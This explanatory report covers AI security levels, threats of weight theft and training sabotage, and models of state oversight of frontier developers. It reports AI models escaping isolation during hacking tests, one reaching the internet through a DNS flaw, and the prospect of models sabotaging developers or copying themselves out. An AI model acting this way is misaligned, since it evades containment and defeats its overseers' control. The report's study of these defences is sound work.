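# Government Involvement in Advanced AI Development: Security Levels and Models of State Oversight

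## What are AI security levels, and what counts as government involvement?

Government involvement in AI development covers any part a state takes in protecting, regulating or running the building of advanced AI models. A small number of private companies, most of them in the United States, build frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time or close to it. The companies own the models, hire the researchers and guard the computers. As the models improve, they become more attractive to thieves, who are likely to include the intelligence services of large states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society, concludes that no company can handle such attackers alone.

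People disagree about what a state should do about this. Following the debate requires a measure of how strong a company's defenses are and a way to tell a light government role from a heavy one. The US research institute RAND published a common scale for defenses in 2024. There is no common scale for government roles, and people often mean very different things by "government involvement."

### What there is to steal or sabotage

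Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focused on the weights because they hold, in a single set of files, the result of everything expensive in AI development: the computing power, the data and the research. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the expense of developing the model but still needs the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

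A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. Developers normally run a model on their own computers, where they can refuse users' requests, log them or cut users off. They lose these controls once someone else has the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Training a model to turn down dangerous requests offers little protection either, because whoever has the weights can strip that training out, as Thiergart (2025) notes in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that when developers publish weights on purpose, the risks spread "irreversibly once weights are released". RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, among the most capable models of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

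Thieves may also target algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make training work, which are found in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. Someone who steals weights gets a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen insight is of little direct use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped rival can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. Insights are also harder to guard, because frontier weights run to terabytes while some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

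An attacker may also want to sabotage an AI project rather than steal from it. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes several ways to do this: poisoning the training data, replacing the real weights with a doctored set, or planting bugs in the training software to slow the project down. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had fired an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with model training. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with a project's code over two months out of discontent with how the company allocated resources. The company said its official projects were unaffected. A foreign intelligence service with an insider could tamper with training in the same way, but more discreetly.

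Thiergart argues that rivals have more reason to sabotage a project once they have caught up with it, particularly when AI systems do much of AI research themselves and a lost month might decide who leads. Thiergart is responding to a common objection to heavy security, that rivals, China above all, are catching up anyway and will soon have little left to steal. The argument is conjecture about a situation nobody has yet faced, and Thiergart concedes that no one knows how long a sabotaged project would take to recover. Still, a defense designed only against theft could leave a project open to sabotage.

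### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND sorted hostile operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing access behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection a system needs against operations at the capacity with the same number.

| Level | Upper size of one operation | Typical attackers | What the security level means |
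|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random | Can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 / SL2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Can likely stop most opportunistic professional attacks |
| OC3 / SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders |
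| OC4 / SL4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | Can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| OC5 / SL5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state access built up over decades | The most capable states, on the handful of operations they care about most | Could plausibly claim to stop most of those operations |

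The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. OC3 includes both criminal gangs and unhappy senior researchers. They have little in common, but RAND groups them together because defending against either costs about the same.

The scale also ranks operations, so the same state can appear at two levels. The leading cyber powers can each mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. Whether a company needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends more on how much a hostile country wants the model than on which country it is. A country's interest depends on what the model can do, so proposals often tie the higher security levels to capability thresholds, which are specified abilities that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them.

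A system that would "likely" defeat one operation may still fail against repeated attempts. RAND scored the feasibility of each type of attack for a single operation, and warned that the chance of some success rises with the number of attempts. As a hypothetical example, if a system defeats any one OC4 operation 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The wording for SL5 is weaker, replacing "likely" with a claim that is only plausible.

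Most of RAND's analysis assumes that the hostile state is a foreign one working in secret. RAND noted that a company will have a much harder time if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets at home. The scale therefore offers little guidance on protecting a developer from its own government, a concern that recurs wherever a government would control access to a model.

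### How far to trust the scale

RAND based the levels on expert judgment. Its researchers interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion gives 31): six national security officials, six information security specialists from industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, the researchers listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They looked for real-world precedents as a check and discarded opinions that the record contradicted. They generally assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack it was meant to stop.

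The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not at all about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This is hard to settle because the most advanced attacks seldom become public, and the national security specialists said that most of those they knew of never had. The highest levels therefore have the least public evidence, though most arguments for government help depend on them.

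RAND called the levels a "rough tool for calibrating" and "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and did not say which level any company should reach. The levels cover only the theft of weights, not sabotage.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, working with 20 experts, have since used the same five attackers to define a separate set of levels for algorithmic insights. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, so saying that a developer "is at SL4" is incomplete without specifying what it is protecting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top level into a list of technical requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the AI companies. The draft covers weights, research, training inputs and model outputs, and aims to keep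 all of them secret, unaltered and available. It is a first version and binds nobody, but a regulator could one day adopt a document of this kind.

### Six degrees of government involvement

Sorted by how much authority the state holds, the possible arrangements run roughly as follows.

1. Advice and shared intelligence. Officials warn companies about who is attacking them and how, and the companies decide what to do. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information sharing second in importance among their priorities for AI security, behind a national policy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states.

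2. Services. The state does things for a company that the company cannot do well itself, such as vetting staff against government records, attacking its systems to find the holes, or paying for protection that makes no commercial sense. Thiergart and colleagues designed the strictest staff checks they thought a private employer could manage, and left open whether these would be enough without government help. Some of the enthusiasm for attack testing calls for a pinch of salt, since several of the authors of *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that sells it, as they disclose.

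3. Mandatory standards with inspection. The law sets a minimum, and someone checks. A separate RAND study of security rules in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that a working regime needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement.

4. Licensing. A company may not train or release a certain kind of model without prior permission. Under an ordinary standard the work goes ahead until an inspector finds fault with it. Under a license it waits for a yes.

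5. A government-owned site with a contractor in charge of daily work. The state owns the buildings and a company or university runs them, as at most US nuclear laboratories.

6. A state-led or state-owned project. Officials set the goals and the timetable, and the state controls the resulting model.

The degrees of involvement are ordered by how much authority the state has, not by how secure the AI is. A government could license a model whose weights sit on a badly protected server, and a private company with good intelligence and vetted staff might be more secure than a careless state project. Governments can also combine degrees, for instance by offering to vet staff for any company that accepts inspection.

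### Securing and directing

Suppose a government agency guards the data center where a company trains its newest model. Its officers check badges, screen the staff and search the racks for hidden devices. This is a securing role, because the state protects the developer's systems, people and sites. Now suppose the agency can also order the company to delay the model's release or to supply the armed forces first. This is a directing role, even if the security measures stay the same, because the state now decides what the company builds, when, or who may use it.

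Many arguments start from the claim that only a state can hold off another state's best operation, and conclude that the state should therefore take charge of AI development. The first claim has decent support, as RAND expected that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. It supports having the state provide guards, vetting and intelligence. Taking charge needs further reasons, such as a belief that companies will release dangerous models or gain too much power, and those reasons don't depend on whether anyone is trying to steal anything.

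A directing role does not require ownership either. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the Frontier Act. According to Transformer's weekly news briefing *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the act would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The companies would keep their sites, staff and weights, but the state would have some power over what they build. Conversely, a state could, at least in theory, own a secure site and leave every research decision to the tenant.

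In practice, securing AI development and directing it overlap at high levels of security. Vetting staff is part of securing a model, but whoever grants clearances also decides who may work on it. Thiergart estimates that an extremely high proportion of technical staff at US AI companies are not US citizens, some of them perhaps irreplaceable, and considers the existing US clearance process too slow for the industry. An agency that applied its usual rules to these companies could halt a research program without intending to direct it.

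## At which security level do companies need the state's help?

A company with enough money and time can probably reach SL3 alone and build most of what SL4 requires. SL5 also requires things a company cannot buy, above all the power to investigate its own staff thoroughly. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach and that achieving it would "likely require assistance from the national security community". But RAND's study covered only measures that companies could take themselves, so it stated this as an expectation without working out a plan for government help.

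Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures are enough against anyone. If so, companies don't need the state at any level. Others thought nothing can seriously hinder a top state, in which case government help would add very little security. The argument for state help at SL5 holds only if strong defenses can work but companies lack some of what they need to build them.

### What changes from SL3 to SL5

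The attackers at SL3 are criminal groups, industrial spies and employees with a grudge. Much of the defense is keeping people away from the weights. RAND pointed out that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to the full weights, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that runs the model but resists copying. It also urged companies to keep the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access to them, hire outsiders to attack the defenses, and set up a program to catch malicious insiders. A company can buy or build all of these defenses.

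At SL4 the attacker is a foreign intelligence service doing its normal work. It has more people and money than attackers at lower levels, as well as legal cover at home and the ability to intercept communications. It can recruit an employee by pressuring a relative abroad, or tamper with a server before it arrives. The defenses are stricter versions of familiar ones, including more isolated networks, inspected hardware and closer supervision of staff. A company can pay for these, but it has to guess which methods the attacker currently favors. A government that knows could tell the company. State help at SL4 is therefore valuable but probably not essential.

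SL5 attackers have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, so a company cannot test its defenses against the techniques it most needs to stop. They can also spend years targeting a single employee. Even a rich private company would find both problems hard to solve on its own.

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard for the SL5 Task Force that made RAND's short remark about "assistance" more concrete. The Task Force began work in March 2025. Thiergart put its membership at around 40 that May, and its technical group alone has since grown to about 100. The people it thanks for their contributions include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding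 to. The first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programs.

For physical security, Thiergart and colleagues adapted the US government's rules for SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), the rooms and buildings where officials handle highly classified material, to remove the government's role. The adapted rules cover a company's models and secrets instead of classified information, and use a private clearance instead of the official one. The company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the site, which the government does for a real SCIF.

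Self-certification lets a company start building without waiting for an agency, but it removes the independent inspector. A security officer who refuses to pass a site may delay the employer's most important training run. Thiergart and colleagues list as unresolved whether self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation". Accrediting these sites would be a fairly small task for the state, since officials already accredit other buildings.

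Some of the gaps in the draft have little to do with the state. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep their memory closed to the host computer even if an attacker controls it. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the host's processor for part of this, and makers of commercial chips generally do not plan for physical attacks. Only the chipmakers can change that, and a new design takes years. No one has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled adversary has poisoned, either. A company could therefore partner with intelligence agencies and still fall short of SL5. A government could, however, pay for research on such problems. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program that would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings.

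### Vetting staff

An employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service can use a valid password to get past many technical defenses. Governments address this risk through security clearances. Investigators start with a long questionnaire (the SF-86 in the United States) and check the person's answers against official records and interviews. A separate adjudicator then weighs factors such as debts and foreign ties and decides whether to grant access.

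A company can imitate the clearance procedure, but it lacks the state's records and legal force. It cannot ask an intelligence agency whether a candidate's former colleague works for a foreign intelligence service. Lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, but someone who lies on a company's copy of it will usually lose no more than the job.

Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless built a private scheme called Sensitivity Levels (SenL). It assigns every position to one of five tiers, based on the position's access to the protected models and the systems around them. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", which the company checks against sources it can lawfully use.

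| Tier | Checks | Obligations added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 | A confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees as well | Giving notice of travel; accepting two-person approval of critical operations |
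| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems; new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting suppliers, needs a SenL-5 escort and leaves a log of what they did. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve any operation on the weights.

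Thiergart and colleagues regard the two-person rule as especially important because private vetting is weak. The rule helps a lot, but vetting still matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 40 custodians and each has an independent 1% chance of working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. The chance that at least two do, enough to defeat the rule, is about 6%. If better vetting halves the risk for each person, that 6% falls to under 2%. The real risk would be higher, since a service that has recruited one custodian can use that person to find a second.

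Employment law weakens private vetting further. In California, where most of the leading US companies have their headquarters, an employer that commissions an outside investigation of a candidate must disclose its nature and scope, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* in Just Security. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the monitoring they want is feasible under privacy law in California and Illinois.

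The March draft said companies "may need to pursue" government help. *Personnel Screening*, an undated rewording by the SL5 Task Force, describes two options. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates under its existing powers. The Task Force considers this the strongest assurance available, but it requires a willing government and perhaps a new law. The other is SenL, which a company can introduce alone, though the Task Force says it "would benefit greatly from government information-sharing". The Task Force describes vetting at the highest tiers as an area of active research, and it lists whether private vetting is sufficient among its *Open Questions*.

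The partnership path is difficult because many people at AI companies are not citizens, and the US government grants full clearances almost exclusively to citizens. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them will be citizens by now, so the figure overstates the difficulty, but those who can't get clearances could go to work for competitors abroad.

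Just Security suggests matching the scrutiny of employees to their access. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Staff who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous weapons knowledge, would face questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something like a full security clearance. US arms-export rules already provide for screening by contacts and conduct, and do not treat nationality alone as a bar. But they are much harsher on Chinese citizens, for whom the government's policy is to deny licenses. China is the largest source of foreign-trained elite researchers.

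Under this proposal, the government would keep the sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would avoid the California disclosure problem and supply what SenL most obviously lacks, without the state having to run the whole process. It seems the most promising way for the state to help with vetting, though few companies would dare to overrule an intelligence agency's advice about an employee.

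State vetting can also miss spies. Aldrich Ames held a clearance at the CIA throughout the nine years he spied for Moscow. A government investigation can lower the risk from each custodian, but a company would still need the two-person rule and the monitoring.

### Intelligence, testing, encryption and guards

Companies can learn about attacks from their own networks, security firms' reports and competitors, but these sources only cover attacks that somebody noticed. An intelligence agency can sometimes monitor a foreign service and learn what it is looking for before it attacks. This advantage is greatest at SL5, because the most advanced operations rarely become public. Agencies can share some intelligence in unclassified form, but the most specific warnings often require a recipient with a clearance, so a company that avoids all government vetting may miss the best intelligence.

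Testing has a similar limit. A private team can attack a company's systems with every method it knows, but a clean result is little evidence that the systems would withstand an unpublished technique that a state has kept in reserve for years. Companies can now also test with their own models, an option they lacked when RAND wrote. OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems or reach the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These models may find flaws that human testers miss, but they cannot supply a state's physical access, its agents or its secret knowledge of other people's equipment. An agency could run a test with its own secret tools and tell the company only which defenses failed, at some risk of exposing the tools.

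For encryption, a company may need the state's advice more than its equipment. Thiergart and colleagues want data that travels between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data. Each device must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a public US standard for commercial products. Governments protect their secrets with stronger options, including "Type 1" devices. The NSA certifies these devices for classified information and controls their distribution. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether the commercial standard is good enough against an SL5 attacker. The NSA is much better placed to judge, and an honest assessment from it might show that companies do not need Type 1 devices.

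They are also unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand such an attacker, even with several encryption devices. If none can, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. Even with approved devices, a company could then find it impractical to train one model across several data centers.

To find and stop foreign spies, work known as counterintelligence, a company can watch its computer accounts, train managers to notice odd behavior and suspend an employee, but it has no power to search a home, tap a phone or make an arrest. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that the engineer had used an internal AI tool to find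 documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

OpenAI disclosed that it had found the device, but federal agents had to make the arrest. The case is weak evidence about SL5 because the allegations don't describe a top-priority state operation and the charge concerns conversations rather than weights. It does illustrate how an AI assistant with wide access to company files can search them for an insider.

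Armed protection is the least urgent of these needs. RAND included armed break-ins among the ways to reach the weights, and the draft standard requires a response to alarms within five minutes where secret material is stored in the open, or 15 minutes where staff have locked it away. Companies can hire guards for this. Private guards with rifles already protect US nuclear power plants under federal rules. A military assault team would outmatch them, but a foreign raid on US soil would come close to an act of war, and a state that can recruit an employee has little reason to try one.

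The US government has offered much of this help in principle. In June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The help could include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, assistance with vetting, better physical and digital security for data centers, and joint research that companies could not carry out alone. The memorandum does not mention armed guards. No company has to accept the offer. The agencies can choose which kinds of help to give, and they depend on Congress for the money.

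### Where the companies stand in late 2026

Estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the leading companies at SL2 or SL3 are out of date, because the companies have since rebuilt many of the systems assessed. There is no good reason to think any of them has reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the Security Level 5 Task Force, describes current best practice as short of SL5 in an undated page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It expects AI to automate AI research before companies reach SL5 on their present course.

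OpenAI did much of its rebuilding in response to its own models. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, the models broke out of the systems meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

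OpenAI then stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored the work case by case. By August it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Engineers isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions, removed vulnerable shared services and cut back permanent access rights. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

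On September 20 a research model in training got past the new barriers and gained limited internet access by exploiting a flaw in the domain name system (DNS) settings, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines and behind network barriers that isolate the entire cluster.

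These measures also help against spies. A model that cannot send data out of a cluster is little help to a thief, and an intruder inside the cluster faces the same barriers. Thiergart and colleagues class a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat and expect the defenses against it to overlap substantially with those against states. But OpenAI's sealed environment covers research and training. Once a model enters everyday internal use, staff can connect it to the wider internet, the company's code and Slack, its messaging system. The SL5 network that Thiergart and colleagues describe would cut internal use off from the outside as well. Containing a model also doesn't show whether the engineer supervising it is trustworthy.

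Five people told The Indian Express that OpenAI employees had been warning leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The company replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. According to a person familiar with the matter, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. Such open access to code especially endangers algorithmic insights, and companies can limit it without the state's help.

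Anthropic also had a security breach in October. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, tried to break in for a few days without success. They then used AI agents, which got in through flaws in third-party business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that the intruders got no source code or weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026), citing The Washington Post, adds that Anthropic called Cathedral's national security claims exaggerated,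 and that another group, Hacktron AI, had entered OpenAI's internal systems in July.

Anthropic has a fair point, because it doesn't keep its models on its business systems, and a company might defend the two very differently. Still, a list of salaries and job offers is useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for employees to recruit. The speed of the attack also matters, because RAND defined its attackers by people, time and money, and AI agents reduce how much of each an attacker needs. A much smaller team may now be able to carry out some operations that took a professional team in 2024, so a defense built to an SL3 or SL4 checklist from that year may no longer stop the attackers it was meant for.

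In November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators can check a company's conduct from within, but they also add to the number of people with inside access who must be vetted.

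The Task Force is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading AI companies and is aiming for 2028, according to Thiergart's profile at MATS, a research training program. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by the same year, and the Task Force regards a company close to having them as the main case for SL5. Even if both dates hold, companies would have almost no time to spare, and a government vetting partnership that needs a new law would have to start well before 2028.

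## Which AI capabilities would call for that level of security?

RAND's scale rates how well a company protects a model but doesn't specify which models need that protection. Companies decide this with capability thresholds, promising to tighten security when tests show that a model has a named ability or is close to having it. Anthropic calls such promises "if-then" commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post about rewriting its own policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had published such policies, and eleven of them had promised to secure their models' weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

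Choosing a security level requires judging how much harm a stolen model could do and who would try to steal it. A model that helps amateurs make nerve gas is dangerous, but amateurs can't break into a well-run data center.

### What the companies have written down

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, but in August the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

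Each company uses its own terms. Anthropic's "ASL-3 protections" combine access controls, filters that block dangerous requests, and security measures. Google's "level 2+" means RAND's SL2 plus extra defenses against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. OpenAI has two thresholds for each capability. A model reaches "High" if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and OpenAI then requires security controls during development and further safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model.

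| Capability | Company | Threshold | Security attached, and any RAND level | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | Lower: can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Higher: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons | ASL-3 protections or stronger at both. Recommends SL4 to the whole industry at the higher one | On its industry-wide recommendations: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
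| | Google | "Provides low to medium resourced actors uplift", adding harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ | Works only if "the entire frontier AI field" does the same |
| | OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known weapons. Critical: helps an expert create "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a biological threat with no human help | Security controls from High upward; no RAND level | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
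| Cyberattack | Anthropic | None listed | None listed | None |
| | Google | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ | As for weapons |
| | OpenAI | Critical: builds working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or plans and runs novel attacks from a general goal | Isolated testing, stronger protection and encryption of weights; no RAND level | As for weapons |
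| Automated AI research | Anthropic | Can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or AI progress doubles in speed | Research on extreme security and full logs of AI development. Recommends SL4 to the whole industry | "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced" |
| | Google | Lower: AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Higher: can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | SL3 at the lower one, SL4 at the higher | SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole" |
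| | OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer. Critical: full automation, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Security controls from High upward; no RAND level | As for weapons |

None of the three names SL5 for any capability, though Anthropic comes closest. For automated research, it wants developers to show that theft would not help anyone, "including those backed by top-tier states", cause a catastrophe, and it estimates that this would take roughly SL4. But RAND's SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, not the few they care about most, which would surely include stealing an automated AI researcher. Anthropic's stated goal therefore sounds more like SL5. Diplomacy could close the gap, because Anthropic would not require developers to defend against anyone who has joined a credible safety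 regime.

The promises are also weaker than a table suggests. Anthropic's SL4 is a recommendation to the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research center GovAI, explains that the company itself commits at the research threshold to pursue goals from a public roadmap, and Anthropic describes those goals as "not hard commitments". Google can accept a lower level than it recommends if it judges the security adequate, for instance because rivals protect similar models no better. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at the Critical threshold.

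Anthropic gave its reasons in February. Under its older policy, it had promised to reduce risk to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. It now thinks the strongest safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and it cited RAND's judgment about SL5 as support. A company that wants to keep training has an obvious interest in saying this. Whatever Anthropic's motive, voluntary policies become weaker at about the security level where state help starts to matter.

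### Who would steal which ability

Google sets a low security level for models that help make weapons because it assumes that the people who would gain most from such a model, who have few resources, are unlikely to be able to steal it. Even so, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, describes level 2+ as a higher bar than Google had set before. Google accepts that states might want a model that helps with cyberattacks, but it expects defenders to use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, and considers stronger security not worth the harm to innovation.

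Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2025, when it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It was considering weapons scenarios in which large numbers of people use a model without its safeguards, and it argued that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft of the weights.

Both arguments leave out what happens after a theft. A criminal group or foreign agency that steals the weights may sell them, publish them or lose them to someone else, giving amateurs access to weights they could not have stolen themselves. Google concedes that a leak "could be highly damaging". Anthropic's higher weapons threshold is based on a much more capable user, a team with millions of dollars and recently trained PhDs. This difference in assumed users probably explains most of the gap between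 Google's 2+ and Anthropic's SL4.

A model that can automate AI research would be most valuable to those with many chips and a national AI program, who are also the most capable of stealing it. It would also give them more than a single ability. Anthropic warns that automated research could make all the other threats "develop very quickly", and Google warns that someone with enough computing power could soon have models far more capable than its other thresholds describe. A single theft could erase a developer's one-year lead. This is the main reason the SL5 Task Force and others cite automated research, more than weapons or hacking, as the trigger for SL5.

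One decent objection is that the weights alone are worth less if the speed-up comes from "systems of models integrated with workflows", as Google expects. Google recommends only SL3 at its lower research threshold for this reason. The objection is weaker at full automation, since a model that can do the whole job could presumably rebuild the workflow. Another objection is that a thief would need enough computing power to run many copies of the model and their experiments. Most thieves couldn't afford that, but the large states that SL5 is meant to stop could.

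In the May 2025 change, Anthropic wrote that its worries about automated research "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and concern AI systems that sabotage the company from inside. If that is the larger danger, containing and monitoring the model matters more than keeping out spies. Intelligence agencies have no particular advantage in that work, so the case for state help at this threshold is weaker. There is still some case for it, because nobody has shown that theft is a minor risk.

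### How close current models are

Companies already act as if their models had reached the lower biological threshold. Anthropic, for example, turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. A long trial in a real laboratory, which the company supported, gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were released before such studies could finish. The threshold for novel weapons is even harder to test, because no one can ethically ask a team to build a new pandemic agent to see whether the model helps.

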